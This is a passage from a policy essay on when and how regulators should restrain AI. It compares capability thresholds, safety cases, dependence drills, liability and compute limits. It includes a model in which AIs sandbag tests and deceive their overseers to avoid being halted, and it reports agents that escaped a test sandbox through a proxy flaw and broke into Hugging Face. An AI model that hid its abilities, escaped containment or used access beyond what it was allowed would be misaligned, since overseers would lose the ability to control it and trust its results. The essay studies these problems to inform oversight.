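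The theorem also requires highly capable AIs to be fairly uncommon, because otherwise people would stop trusting low scores. Suppose letting a weak AI continue is worth 10 to people, a capable and aligned one 50, and a capable but misaligned one −100. If half of capable AIs are misaligned, a capable AI is worth −25 on average, so people would halt it if they knew it was capable. With the same 30 percent chance of detection, people would still let a low-scoring AI continue as long as no more than about 36 percent of AIs are highly capable. If 20 percent are highly capable, people get 8 on average when every AI shows its ability and 4.5 when the capable ones hide it.

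In this model, the rule gives even aligned AIs a reason to deceive their overseers. They hide their ability because people would otherwise halt them along with misaligned ones. So an evaluator who catches an AI concealing something can't infer from that whether it is misaligned.

It is unclear whether real systems reason this way. A system would have to know about the rule, care enough about continuing to operate, and be able to control its score. Mohseni cites research in which language models underperformed on capability tests when researchers prompted or trained them to. This is evidence that models can lower their scores, but it does not show whether they would have a motive to do so on their own.

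Companies have a clearer motive to cheat on tests, and a similar calculation applies to them. According to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual sales under the AI Act, or $0.9 billion for a company with sales of $30 billion. If an honest test would stop that company from releasing a model worth $5 billion, and the regulator catches 30 percent of cheats, cheating brings an expected $3.5 billion against an expected fine of $0.27 billion. The fine alone would not deter the company, though lost reputation and lawsuits might.

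Mohseni advises against making a halt depend on capability alone. His inequality also suggests that a milder consequence could produce more honest test results. In the first example, if a high score led only to safeguards that took 15 of the AI's 100, hiding its ability would save it 0.7 × 15, or 10.5, but still lose it 20, so it would do better to show its ability. A regulator needs a much more reliable test to impose severe restrictions than to require closer supervision.

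### Requiring proof of control

A regulator could instead require a developer to show that it can control its system before continuing. Developers would do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators already require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The main attraction is that a developer could not continue if the evidence were inconclusive, whereas under a capability threshold an inconclusive test usually leaves it free to do so.

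The evidence required can be very large. As with the lender's test conversations, 3,000 trials without an escape would suggest a true rate below one in 1,000. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. With 20,000 agents, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 20 escapes. The developer would need about 60,000 trials without an escape to show that it should expect fewer than one escape among those agents, and it might have to repeat the trials after changing the model.

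A safety case can also rely on the barriers that contain a system instead of a count of its escapes. OpenAI's agents could reach the internet only through a proxy that fetched software packages, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). A safety case written in June could reasonably have relied on that proxy, but in July the models found a previously unknown flaw in it and escaped through it. Evidence of control therefore depends on an estimate of what the system can do, so it shares some of the problems of capability testing.

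A control requirement addresses what worries people more directly than a capability threshold does. A very capable system behind strong barriers could meet the requirement, while a weaker one with access to a company's bank account might not.

EU law is less clear about control before a product goes on sale. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the AI Act's rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On this reading, the rules apply only after control has been lost, which is too late to prevent the loss. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all.

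### Using AI's dependence on people

Mohseni advises tracking how much AI depends on people. A government could turn that into a legal threshold, though he doesn't propose one. Such a threshold would reflect people's leverage more closely than any benchmark does.

Officials might measure independence with a drill. If an automated chip plant kept 60 percent of its output during a month without human staff, it would score 0.6. In the earlier example from Mohseni's model, exchange could no longer protect people once AI as a whole reached 0.8. The drill would probably exaggerate independence, because spare parts last for a while and machines wear out slowly. Officials would have to measure output rather than count employees, because an owner could keep unneeded staff on the payroll.

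Officials could monitor a legal trigger based on how much AI depends on people to run physical industry, because industry changes slowly and factories are hard to hide. But this trigger would have done nothing about the incidents of July 2026, which happened while AI still depended on people for almost everything. It would not help a loan applicant either. It would be suited to deciding when a country should stop automating its power stations and chip plants, a decision that involves few companies and a long planning period.

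### What regulators know

Each of these triggers needs information that developers have and regulators mostly don't. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

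On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests, including how many there had been, which models were involved, and what had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen says the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She adds that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

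A formal question, with a fine for misleading answers, may be enough to uncover incidents that a company knows about. Finding incidents the company doesn't know about requires an investigation, and Mondaq notes that the AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model if the information it receives is insufficient.

As of December 2026, the Commission says only that it has sent requests for the inquiry and is assessing the replies. Newsit relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January. The AI Office is also trying to follow the technology more generally. In November it presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

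Barnett would go further. At a minimum, he wants companies to report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of chips, with legal protection for employees who expose wrongdoing. Governments could add outside audits, regular staff interviews, and inspectors who work permanently inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at power plants. A resident inspector might notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about in a letter, but after a few years in the company's offices she could also come to see things as it does. She would need a legal right to report what she found, since METR's experience at Anthropic shows how much a company can remove when it controls publication.

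Regulators who rely on companies for information may also adopt the companies' view of the problem. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face break-in steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

### Liability as a way round the measurement

The information gap can justify a law without anyone having to measure it. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil points out that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would be liable even if it had hired and trained him carefully. When an AI agent does the same, American law generally requires the victim to prove that the company was negligent. The company holds most of the evidence, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in training such a model.

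Weil would apply rules like those for people who keep wild animals. The owner of a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was good. Under such rules, a court would have to decide whether the company's agent caused the damage, but not how capable the agent was or whether the company had behaved reasonably. Investigators would still have to identify the agent. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not learn whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward.

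Strict liability also resists sandbagging, because a low test score doesn't reduce the damages owed. It could replace a measured trigger for moderate harms such as a hacked server or an unfair loan, but probably not for the catastrophes that Scherer conceded it might fail to prevent.

### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

Some restrictions may become impossible if governments wait for good measurements. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks what would prevent governments from restraining AI later if they decided they had to. He has in mind a system in which states would prohibit training above a compute threshold, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

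He identifies fifteen developments that could make this plan much harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. Four are reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them, and society's growing dependence on AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: more efficient algorithms, new methods that need far less training compute, the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without human help.

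Training a dangerous model is on the list because a company that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival state. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The numbers that make up one of the largest open models fill about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and normal training already creates many copies. The difficulty of proving deletion is a serious objection to relying on capability tests alone, because they can show that a model is too dangerous to exist only after it has been trained. A compute threshold is cruder, but it can apply before training begins.

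Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be able to automate AI research. He concludes that governments should act early and recommends location trackers on new chips, export controls on chipmaking equipment, and research into ways of checking what a data centre is doing. He expects these steps to cost relatively little today.

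I don't think that argument supports an immediate ban, and Barnett doesn't use it for one. A clear warning sign is absent at every level of AI capability, so a government can't use that absence alone to decide when to stop. The argument better supports preparations that would be useful under several policies and that a government could later abandon. Some of his preparations are less neutral than they look. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing from large cloud companies instead, which would strengthen companies that are already powerful.

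### The costs of restriction and who complies

A ban on training new models would delay any benefits from them, which might include faster medical research. Allowing existing models to run would reduce this loss but not remove it. Barnett thinks the losses from restraint will grow as businesses build AI into their work, which is one of his reasons for acting before that happens.

The benefit depends heavily on who else complies. As an illustration, let a one-year pause cost a country $500 billion in lost benefits, and let an AI disaster cost it $50 trillion. The pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. A pause by all the leading countries might lower it by two points. If the others carried on, the same pause might lower it by only half a point, and the country would have paid more than it gained. (These figures are invented, and many people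 would reject putting a price on a disaster that could kill everyone. The effect of other countries' compliance doesn't depend on the exact numbers.)

Compliance with a ban will be difficult to verify. States may build up secret stocks of chips before it begins, and armies may refuse to let foreigners into their data centres. Barnett takes some hope from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their distrust. Inspectors can count missiles, but for AI they would also have to check what researchers were working on, perhaps through regular interviews. That would considerably restrict people who had broken no law.

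Companies disagree about restrictions too. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Nvidia's alliance for open security tools and other firms, including OpenAI, signed a letter asking American policymakers to avoid premature limits on open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had never wanted to ban open models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Help Net Security reports that he denied openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted each model rigorously tested before release to settle the question. His proposal is another capability trigger. If a faulty test missed a model's dangerous capabilities, the mistake would be permanent, because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

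### How to tell whether a rule works

If the EU keeps a compute threshold, researchers should check whether models cluster just below it, for example at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster would suggest that developers were designing around the law, much as people report incomes slightly below the level where a tax starts. Researchers could also compare serious incidents among models slightly above and slightly below the threshold. If the two groups were otherwise similar and the regulated models had fewer incidents per million hours of use, the duties would probably be helping. If most serious incidents came from models far below the threshold, the Commission would have chosen the wrong trigger.

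Capability tests need to be checked for accuracy. A second team, given full access to the model and rewarded for every point it adds to the score, could repeat a random sample of developers' tests. If developers reported 40 percent on a hacking test and the second team regularly got 70, officials would know that the reported scores were unreliable, whether the cause was fraud, sandbagging or poor technique. Outsiders could test a safety case in a similar way, by trying to break the barriers it describes.

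Virkkunen's complaint suggests a simple measure for reporting laws: the share of serious incidents that a regulator learns of from the company before reading about them in a newspaper. That share could rise because journalists had stopped finding incidents, so regulators would also need random inspections.

Governments could also rehearse the restraint Barnett describes without imposing it. They could ask a developer, without warning, to stop a training run for a day and prove to inspectors that it had stopped. They could also try to find every advanced chip that manufacturers had shipped to a country. If inspectors found 930,000 of a million chips, or 93 percent, the missing 70,000 could still be enough to train a frontier model, by Barnett's estimate.
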